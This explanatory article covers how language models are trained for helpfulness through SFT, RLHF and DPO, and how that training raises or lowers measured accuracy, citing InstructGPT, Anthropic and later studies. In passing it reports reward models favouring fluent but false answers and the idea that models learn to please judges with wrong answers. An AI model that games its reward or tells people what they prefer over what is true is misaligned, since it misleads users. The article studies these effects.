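# Helpfulness training and measured accuracy in language models

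## How models are trained to be helpful, and how helpfulness and accuracy are scored

A language model trained only to predict text will often continue a question with more questions, while an assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answers it. The company's January 2022 post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example in which the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3, a text predictor, produced more requests of the same kind, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's judgments of its answers, began its reply with "People went to the moon".

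That further training also affects how models do on tests with right and wrong answers, such as professional exams. Scores can rise, fall or hardly change, and researchers disagree about why. Much of the disagreement depends on what the training optimizes and how people score the results.

A model's response may contain the correct answer and still be poor. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large text predictor. It continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to Jeb Bush, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. In a shorter example from a University of Washington lecture in spring 2026, a model responds to "What is 2+2?" with "Four", adds that this becomes 0 when you differentiate it, and starts on a question in Chinese about catching up with light. A scorer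 who read only the first words would mark both outputs correct, but might not after reading them in full.

### From text prediction to an assistant

Training begins with a very large body of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model. The probability it gives a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities it gives the answer's tokens. The training objective does not favor answering a question over following it with another question. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, made this point with the moon-landing prompt in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

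The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. After one pass through the data, the model was already getting worse at predicting example answers it had not seen, but further passes kept raising people's ratings, so they trained it for sixteen passes.

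OpenAI's contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in the training data and asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. The researchers told workers in the instructions that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

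The comparisons train a reward model, which predicts as a single number how much people would like an answer. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard mathematics. The probability that a person prefers one answer depends on the gap between the two rewards, through the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and training minimizes the loss

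$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. $D$ is the set of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it, $\log$ the natural logarithm, and $r_\phi$ the reward model with parameters $\phi$. If the reward model gives both answers the same reward, the loss on that pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the winner's reward is one point higher than the loser's, and rises to 1.31 if it is one point lower.

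The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for two answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change it. Rewards therefore have no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scale until the contractors' example answers averaged 0. A high reward means that people would like an answer better than the alternatives, but the answer could still be bad or false.

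In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (typically proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the language model toward higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

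In this formula, $D$ supplies only the prompts. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has parameters $\theta$ and generates the answers $y$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers sampled from $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as $\pi_\theta$ puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

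The penalty exists because the reward model has learned only from certain kinds of answers. Its scores become unreliable for answers very different from those, and the language model can earn reward for answers that nobody likes. The strength of the penalty varies a lot. Bai and colleagues set its weight at 0.001 while the divergence mostly stayed under 100, so the penalty was mostly less than a tenth of a reward point, and they thought it might be unnecessary. The penalty also covers only the kinds of prompts that appear in training, so it doesn't directly penalize a model for getting worse at French translation, for example, if no prompt asks for French. After scores fell on some public tests, Ouyang and colleagues added another term that keeps rewarding the model for predicting ordinary text.

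Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the model that maximizes the RLHF objective for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But preferences depend only on the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains, with the model in training in place of the ideal one, is $h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, a reward computed from the language model's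 own probabilities. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

$D$ is again the set of comparisons, and the other symbols are the same as before. Training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, most strongly for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

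Under the formula for $\pi^*$, ideal preference training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends on its reward. An answer that the reference model could never give therefore stays impossible, but the odds among possible answers can change greatly. With $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Real training only approximates this ideal, and it changes parameters that the model also uses for everything else. Neither objective contains a term for correctness, so correctness counts only to the extent that the people comparing answers noticed it and cared about it.

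Lambert describes today's recipe for training assistants as SFT, then preference training, then an additional stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This last stage trains for correctness, because the reward comes from checking the answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. A difference in test scores between a base model and a finished 2026 assistant is therefore poor evidence about the effect of preference training alone. Cleaner experiments compare a model just before and just after preference training.

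### Scoring helpfulness

The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. Ouyang and colleagues compared all their models with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, because its performance was near the middle of the group. They also had contractors rate each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and mark particular faults, such as made-up facts or a failure to follow the instruction.

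With many models, researchers often convert win rates to Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If one model stands $\Delta$ Elo points above another, its expected win rate is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

This is the logistic curve of the reward model on a different scale, and one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

| Reward gap | Elo gap | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
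| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.58 | 100 | 64% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 1.73 | 301 | 85% |

If the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, it predicts that 73% of people would choose A, since $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$. A preference rate can also be converted into a score difference. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 300 Elo points, since $400 \times \log_{10}(0.85/0.15) \approx 300$. Neither number measures whether the answers are true, because one answer can be preferred over another when both are false.

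Bai and colleagues found a case where the reward model scored a fluent but inaccurate reply much higher than one that admitted not knowing the answer and suggested a web search. The question was how US presidential elections work. The fluent reply was detailed but gave the number of electors as 270, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward model had never been trained on human-written replies like these, which may explain the error, so the example shows that such errors can happen but not how often.

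The 73% is a prediction and can be wrong. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's predicted probabilities matched people's choices very well on ordinary helpfulness data. But as training pushed rewards higher, the Elo scores from crowdworkers no longer agreed with those the reward model implied.

Human judges may also miss differences between models. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that Elo scores rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. They did not think the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed the similar scores to the judging, because crowdworkers had brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly.

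Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model as the judge instead. A language model can choose the better of two answers, or a reward model can score each one. The choice of judge affects the results. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) compared models' scores on standard tests with the preferences of four reward models. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the two was about zero (−0.05) with one reward model and 0.32 with another.

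### Scoring accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly under a fixed scoring rule. The choice of rule affects measured accuracy more than one might expect.

To test a model on multiple-choice questions, such as those in the widely used exam collection MMLU, the tester can label the options with letters and see which letter the model picks. Or the tester can leave out the letters, compute the probability that the model gives to the full text of each option, and count the most probable one as its answer. The second method suits a base model, which would otherwise ramble, because it doesn't require the model to write anything.

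The total probability of an answer option shrinks with its length. An option of ten tokens at 0.5 each has a total probability of about 0.001, while one of three tokens at 0.3 each has 0.027, so the short option wins even though each token of the long one has a higher probability. Averaging over tokens makes the long option win instead. Askell and colleagues used a third formula on their own tests, $\log[P(a\mid q)/P(a)]$, which measures how much the question $q$ raises the probability of the answer $a$, and reported that the choice of formula significantly affected the results.

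For questions with short factual answers, testers often use exact match, in which a program compares the model's answer with an accepted one. A strict version marks "That would be Paris, the French capital" wrong if the accepted answer is "Paris", which penalizes the conversational style that people reward. Longer answers have to be graded by a person or another model. Ouyang and colleagues had people grade answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored truthfulness and informativeness separately, because a model that always declines to comment never says anything false. Computer code is easier to grade because the tester can run it.

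The prompt also affects measured performance. In zero-shot testing, the model sees only the question. In few-shot testing, it first sees some worked examples, which show a base model that an answer should come next and what form it should take. Two of the InstructGPT authors each spent an hour competing to find the best opening text for GPT-3. When GPT-3 was given the winning text, InstructGPT's win rate against it dropped from 85% to 71%. In Elo terms, the lead shrank from about 300 points to about 155, so a well-chosen prompt could achieve nearly half of what had looked like the effect of training.

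The format of a test can change accuracy by similar amounts. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed scores far more than the intervention they were studying. Bai and colleagues found that listing the options in a multiple-choice question tended to help large models and hurt small ones. They also warned that preference training narrows the range of text a model is likely to write, so the model may be unlikely to write any of the answers a rigid test permits. A fair comparison requires the same format before and after training, but that format may still suit one of the two models better.

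### The alignment tax

Training a model to behave as people want can change its measured task performance. Researchers call a loss from this training an alignment tax and a gain an alignment bonus.

The phrase "alignment tax" is older than chat assistants and used to have a broader meaning. Wiktionary's entry traces it to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry still uses the broad sense, any additional cost of making AI aligned, and lists a 2017 article by Yudkowsky on the extra development time involved.

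Among Wiktionary's quotations, the earliest to use "alignment tax" for language models is from Askell and colleagues, in December 2021. In a section headed "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", they tested the effect of putting fourteen example conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before each test question, or of training a model to behave as if the conversations were there. They did not measure the effect of preference training in that section. On Python programming problems, the conversations lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, scores fell slightly at every model size.

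Ouyang and colleagues applied the term "alignment tax" to RLHF three months later. OpenAI explained to general readers that training a model only on customers' tasks can make it worse at some academic tasks. Bai and colleagues then reported that their larger models improved on zero-shot tests, which they called "alignment bonuses", and did not change on few-shot tests.

Leike later distinguished three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: lower performance, development effort, and delay before release. Only lower performance is discussed below. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computation an aligned model needs to match its score before alignment. If the model has to write two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computation, and the tax is 100%. Most studies simply measure the drop in test score. Some authors now write "safety tax" instead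 of "alignment tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, uses the term for both lost general ability and the difficulty of putting a method into practice.

There are three main explanations for these losses and gains in accuracy. The first is that training on preferences makes the model forget part of what it learned from predicting text. The second is that this training mostly changes which of its possible answers the model gives, so its ability stays intact or shows more fully. The third is that the model learns to please the people judging it, and gives wrong answers where they preferred them to right ones.

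## The view that preference training makes models forget

A neural network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one, because both tasks use the same parameters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. On this view, preference training is one such new task. The base model learned to translate French and answer questions about a passage because those skills helped it predict text. Preference training adjusts the same parameters toward answers that people like, and skills that the training prompts rarely require can deteriorate.

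For a small change in the parameters, the effect on an old skill is roughly

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{old}} \approx \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta)\cdot \Delta\theta.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model's loss on the old task, $\Delta\theta$ is the change that training makes to the parameters, and the gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the direction in which the old loss rises fastest. If the product is positive, the model gets worse at the old task. If it is negative, the model gets better, and if the two are perpendicular, the old loss barely changes. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applies this idea to safety training. Its method computes gradients on small sets of reasoning, coding and truthfulness examples, and treats the space those gradients span as the general ability to protect. Ordinary preference training has no such protection,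 but the formula doesn't predict whether a given skill will get worse or better, so that has to be measured.

### What InstructGPT lost

The best-known measurements come from InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The contractors preferred the largest version to GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even the smallest version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

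Reinforcement learning nevertheless lowered scores on several public tests. SQuADv2 asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP asks questions that require reasoning over the facts in a passage, such as which age group in a town is the second largest. In HellaSwag the model has to pick the most sensible of four continuations of a scene. The fourth test is translation from French to English. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models:

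| Test | Worked examples in prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | no | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | no | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (F1) | yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | no | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
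| French to English (BLEU) | no | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The PPO column shows RLHF as described above, and PPO-ptx is the remedy Ouyang and colleagues adopted for InstructGPT. When prompts contained no worked examples, plain PPO lowered the model's score by more than 20 points on SQuADv2, about 15 points in translation, and more than half on DROP.

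The training prompts give the forgetting view some support, because the skills that suffered most were ones the training had hardly exercised. Contractors sorted the prompts used for the reward model and classed only 2.6% as questions about a supplied text, compared with 45.6% as requests for open-ended writing. More than 96% of the data was in English.

However, part of the loss may come from the scoring. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the accepted one, combining the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the accepted words that appear. If the accepted answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "People aged 25 to 44", three of the model's five words match and all three accepted words appear, so F1 is $2 \times 0.6 \times 1/(0.6+1) = 0.75$. The answer is correct but loses a quarter of the credit because of the two extra words. BLEU, the translation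 score, also compares wording with a reference.

The SFT model's results on DROP look like a case of this. It scored almost 12 points below GPT-3 without worked examples but slightly above it with four example passages in the prompt, so it could evidently still do the task. Plain PPO's results are harder to explain this way, because it remained 7.5 points behind GPT-3 even with the examples. Wordiness also can't easily explain the loss on HellaSwag, where the model writes nothing and the tester compares the probabilities it gives to four continuations. That loss, three to four points, is the smallest of the four, but it is the best evidence in the table that plain PPO made the model worse at predicting text.

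In theory, reinforcement learning might be expected to do less damage than SFT, because it samples answers from the model itself and makes some of them more likely, while SFT pushes the model toward text that other people wrote and that the model might never have produced. Yet PPO scored below SFT in seven of the table's eight rows. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because PPO started from a different SFT model, which had made two passes through the example answers instead of sixteen and had also trained on some ordinary text. That lighter training makes it more likely that reinforcement learning did much of the damage, but Ouyang and colleagues did not publish test scores for the starting model.

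### Practicing text prediction during training

If a model loses skills for lack of practice, more practice should help. The text-prediction term that Ouyang and colleagues added to the reinforcement learning provides it. The resulting method, PPO-ptx, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

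The first part is the usual RLHF objective, with the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.02$. In the second part, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, and the term grows as the model assigns $z$ a higher probability. The coefficient $\gamma$ is 0 for plain PPO and 27.8 for PPO-ptx. For each small batch, the software computed one gradient from the rewards and another from the passages, multiplied the second by 27.8 and added the two. The training used about two million passages, eight for every answer the model wrote, and took twice as long as plain PPO.

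The remedy worked well on some tests and poorly on others. HellaSwag scores rose above GPT-3's. On SQuADv2 the model matched GPT-3 when given worked examples, but stayed more than four points behind without them. In translation without examples it regained about 10 of the 15 lost points, and on DROP only 2 of 14. The contractors liked the answers about as much as before. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model for twice as long with the same method, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's but drifted slightly below them. Forgetting faster than the practice could make up for would produce a slow decline like this.

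If the losses occurred simply because the model had moved too far from where it started, a stronger KL penalty should fix them. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with $\gamma$ at 0 and GPT-3 as the reference model. They raised $\beta$ step by step to 2.0, 100 times the default, but the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward on new prompts fell sharply. Mixing in text prediction with a $\gamma$ of 20 or more was enough to recover both scores at the same model size.

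The passages in PPO-ptx cover a far wider range of text than the training prompts, and the KL penalty applies only to those prompts. This result therefore suggests that the damage is mostly outside the situations that the preference training covered, as the forgetting view predicts.

The experiment was limited to one small model and two reading tests. At that size, the sixteen-pass SFT model scored only 36.9 on SQuADv2 without examples, below both GPT-3 (52.0) and plain PPO (45.4). Some damage may therefore have happened before reinforcement learning, when there was no KL penalty. Training on ordinary text could also restore the habit of continuing a document in its own format, which would raise F1 scores even if the model had never lost any knowledge.

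### What InstructGPT gained

The same study contains large gains, which forgetting doesn't explain. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, 28.4% of the largest GPT-3 model's answers were true, compared with 51.5% for the SFT model and 75.5% for plain PPO. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25.1% for GPT-3 to 75.2% for PPO, so the gain did not come simply from avoiding answers. These percentages come from grader models trained by OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues called the improvement in their human evaluation "small but significant". Accuracy on a test of whether a conclusion follows from a passage also rose, from 56.3% to 70.4%.

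PPO-ptx was somewhat less truthful than plain PPO, at 71.2%. The difference was much larger when the prompt also told the model to avoid myths and to answer "I have no comment" unless it was certain. Plain PPO then gave true answers 94.4% of the time and PPO-ptx only 61.0%. Text from the internet repeats many misconceptions, and training PPO-ptx to predict that text may have brought some of them back. If so, some of the forgetting caused by preference training makes models more truthful.

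### How DPO can push down good answers

DPO, which came after InstructGPT, can make a good answer less likely even when the training data marks it as preferred. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, so training can reduce it by lowering the probability of both, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Noam Razin and colleagues identified this effect and named it likelihood displacement, according to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026).

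Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, give an extreme example. The prompt asks how many minutes a printer needs for 200 pages if it prints 17 a minute. Both answers in the pair correctly arrive at 12, and their rewards are nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.91. DPO changed the logarithms of their probabilities as follows:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
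| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model before DPO is the reference, the preferred answer now has a reward of $0.1 \times (-121.5 + 14.3) = -10.7$ and the rejected one about −40.0. The gap of 29.3 reduces the loss on this pair from 0.69 to almost zero. The training has succeeded by the standard of the DPO loss, even though the probability of the preferred answer has fallen by a factor of more than $10^{46}$.

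Lan and colleagues also measured how often this happens, using pairs that the model had not trained on. When the rewards of the two answers differed by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, DPO lowered the probability of both answers in 75.9% of pairs. The share was 55.4% for gaps between 0.1 and 0.3, and 11.0% for gaps between 0.3 and 0.5. So the problem mainly concerns pairs whose answers are about equally good, which DPO still has to separate.

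The probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers are also hard to change independently. *ChainPrune* (2026) notes that they often rise or fall together under DPO and the related method SimPO, because the gradients for the two answers interfere with each other. It uses this effect to analyze why models got worse at reasoning when they were trained to prefer short solutions.

Probabilities add up to one, so any probability the two answers lose must go to other answers. In Yuan's summary of work by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland, the push away from rejected answers dominates DPO training and tends to concentrate probability on whichever token is already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland called this the squeezing effect.

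A small calculation shows why. A model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities with $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose that training could adjust these scores directly, and that it takes a step of size $\eta$ to make token C less likely. The scores change by

$$\Delta z_C = -\eta\,(1-p_C), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i \ \text{ for every other token } i.$$

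The other tokens all get a boost proportional to the probability they already have. If tokens A, B and C start at 60%, 30% and 10%, a step with $\eta = 1$ brings them to about 71%, 26% and 3%. Token B has become less likely even though the training did not penalize it. If a correct answer needs B at this point, the model is now less likely to give that answer. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, which works against this effect, but Lan and colleagues' figures suggest that this push is often too weak.

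Neither effect necessarily lowers accuracy. A model can stop using one wording of "the printer needs 12 minutes" and still give the right number. Yuan reports that Razin and colleagues regarded displacement as catastrophic only when the probability flows to answers with the opposite meaning. In another example from Lan and colleagues, the model had to multiply two integers. After DPO, it rambled so much in one of its two answers that the reward was only 0.43, but both answers reached the correct result, 120.

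Their broader results are also mixed. DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers, from 10.9% to 22.5%. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 35.3% to 46.3%, but the average grade from GPT-4 on another set of 80 questions fell from 8.89 to 8.47 out of 10. These scores all come from model judges, so they are only indirect evidence about accuracy.

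Preference training may do more harm on tasks with a single right answer. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that a ranking is enough for creative writing, where one text only has to be better than another, but not for reasoning, where the model needs a high probability of being right. In its experiments, the reward of the preferred answers stopped growing steadily late in DPO training, while the reward of the rejected ones fell drastically. But in Yuan's own experiments, some tasks suffered far more than others even though the training included a term that held the preferred answers' probability steady, so displacement of the preferred answers can't be the whole explanation there.

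### DPO and logic problems

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for a direct link between success at DPO and failure at reasoning. Pollanen trained three open base models of about 7 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B) with thirteen values of $\beta$, starting from a fresh copy each time. The study compared the preference margin, which is the gap between preferred and rejected answers that DPO tries to widen, with a score on three short logic problems. The score was the log-probability per token of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive value means that the model favors the right answer.

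Across the thirteen versions of LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the two margins was −0.91. A developer who chose the version with the largest preference margin would have tended to get one worse at logic.

That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because it is based on only three problems and on probabilities instead of accuracy. Pollanen describes LLaMA-2's logic results as flat across the settings, and a correlation can be strong even when the differences behind it are tiny. For Mistral-7B, the correlation on logic was weakly positive, at 0.27. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, was highest at $\beta = 0.02$, where its logic margin was just below zero, so the three problems were a poor predictor of its math accuracy. The correlation also compares trained models with one another, so it doesn't measure how much any of them lost relative to its base model.

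Because $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, a larger value should keep the model closer to its reference model, but Pollanen treats it as stronger pressure to satisfy preferences. The thirteen settings therefore don't form a simple scale from light to heavy preference training.

Pollanen's second experiment bears more directly on forgetting. One group of models trained for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.01$, and a second group trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Over five runs, the first group ended with an average logic margin of +0.29 and the second with −0.12 ($p = 0.032$). Pollanen concluded that the higher setting had done damage that the lower one could not undo. But the second group had trained for twice as long, and the extra training alone might have caused the drop. The summary of *Capability Traps in DPO*, which appears to be a later version of this study, describes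 similar lasting damage to models' mathematics and formatting.

### A geometric account of the tax

The experiments so far do not explain why some skills suffer and others don't. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a mathematical explanation. The theory is about safety training, but Young says it could also describe training for helpfulness.

Inside a language model, each stretch of text becomes a long list of $d$ numbers, its representation. Young assumes that the quality which training aims for corresponds to one direction $v$ in the space of these lists, and that each ability corresponds to a direction $c_i$, all of length one. Training shifts the representations by some $\delta$ whose length is at most $B$, a limit that stands in for the KL penalty. The desired quality then changes by $v\cdot\delta$ and ability $i$ by $c_i\cdot\delta$. Young defines the tax rate as

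$$\tau = \lVert P_C\, v\rVert^2,$$

where $P_C\,v$ is the part of $v$ that lies in the space spanned by the ability directions. The rate runs from 0 to 1. With a single ability at an angle $\alpha$ to $v$, it is $\cos^2\alpha$. The largest improvement that leaves every ability unchanged is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$.

If the cosine is 0.2 or −0.2, then $\tau = 0.04$, and training that avoids the ability's direction can still achieve $\sqrt{0.96}$, or 98%, of the maximum improvement. Training that moves directly along $v$ achieves all of it, but raises or lowers the ability by $0.2B$. Under these assumptions, an avoidable loss can still occur because nothing in the training objective prevents it. Young also uses the geometry to explain why averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF makes a good compromise.

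Because of the squaring in its formula, $\tau$ does not show whether the ability rises or falls. When $\tau = 1$, a gain in safety requires a loss of capability only if the two directions are opposed, though Young writes that it always does. If the directions coincide, Young's equation for the trade-off becomes $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, where the symbols are the changes in safety and capability, so both improve together. A high $\tau$ means that training will affect an ability strongly, whether the result is an alignment bonus or an alignment tax.

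Young's theory predicts that part of the tax shrinks as models get wider. In a model with few dimensions, unrelated features have to share space, so their directions overlap by accident. The tax from this overlap should fall roughly in proportion to $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, as long as the number of abilities stays fixed. Another part comes from real connections between tasks, as when persuasive and manipulative writing draw on the same skill, and making the model larger does not remove it. Young derives these results from the theory's assumptions and has not tested them on a model. They also hold only for small changes to the representations.

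InstructGPT's scores allow a rough comparison. Without worked examples, plain PPO lowered the SQuADv2 score of the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 6.6 points, the 6-billion one by 11.2 and the 175-billion one by 20.6. On DROP, the scores fell by 3.0, 7.6 and 14.5 points. These results don't refute Young, because the larger models started with higher scores and training may not have changed all three models by the same amount. But a month later, researchers at Anthropic found the opposite pattern, with losses in their small models.

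## The view that preference training leaves ability intact or brings it out

A base model can be able to answer a question and still continue the text without answering it, as GPT-3 did with the moon landing. On this view, preference training mainly makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has. Test scores should then stay level or rise, with the largest gains when the prompt contains no examples of the desired answer.

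Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found this pattern in 2022, but only in their larger models. They averaged accuracy over seven tests: MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, TriviaQA and three sets of science questions. After RLHF, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher without worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and about the same with them (few-shot). This is consistent with the idea that RLHF teaches a model what kind of answer the tester wants, since it should then add little when worked examples already show this.

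Programming gave similar results. Bai and colleagues applied their usual RLHF, which involved hardly any conversations about code, to models with extra training on Python code. The larger models then wrote more working functions than before, and the smaller ones wrote fewer. The larger models can't have learned much programming from those conversations, so Bai and colleagues presumed that these models had become better at following instructions in general.

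TriviaQA was the exception, as even the large models did not improve on it. It tests recall of facts, and learning to follow instructions better doesn't give a model facts it never learned. But TriviaQA also requires a short written answer instead of a choice among options, so a change in answer style could have hidden a gain.

RLHF lowered accuracy in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, an effect Bai and colleagues called a "severe" alignment tax. They pointed to earlier evidence that larger models forget less when they learn something new. They also noted that crowdworkers had produced the training data by chatting with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better.

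None of this explains why InstructGPT's losses grew with size. Mixing in text prediction can't account for the difference, because Anthropic's recipe didn't include it. The kind of test may explain part of it, because InstructGPT lost the most on tests that compare the model's own wording with a reference, while most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice. But plain PPO also lowered InstructGPT's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which Anthropic's large models improved. The companies also used different data and training settings, and Anthropic trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, any of which could matter.

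### GPT-4's exam scores

The best-known evidence for this view is a comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams, ranging from law school admission to wine theory. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from learning to predict text.

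Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average did. They rose on 13 and fell on 15, and the typical change was between five and six points. The table lists the five largest gains, the five largest losses and the exam with the most questions, a self-assessment for doctors. OpenAI published the question counts as part of a check for exam questions that had leaked into the training data. The last column is calculated from the scores and the counts.

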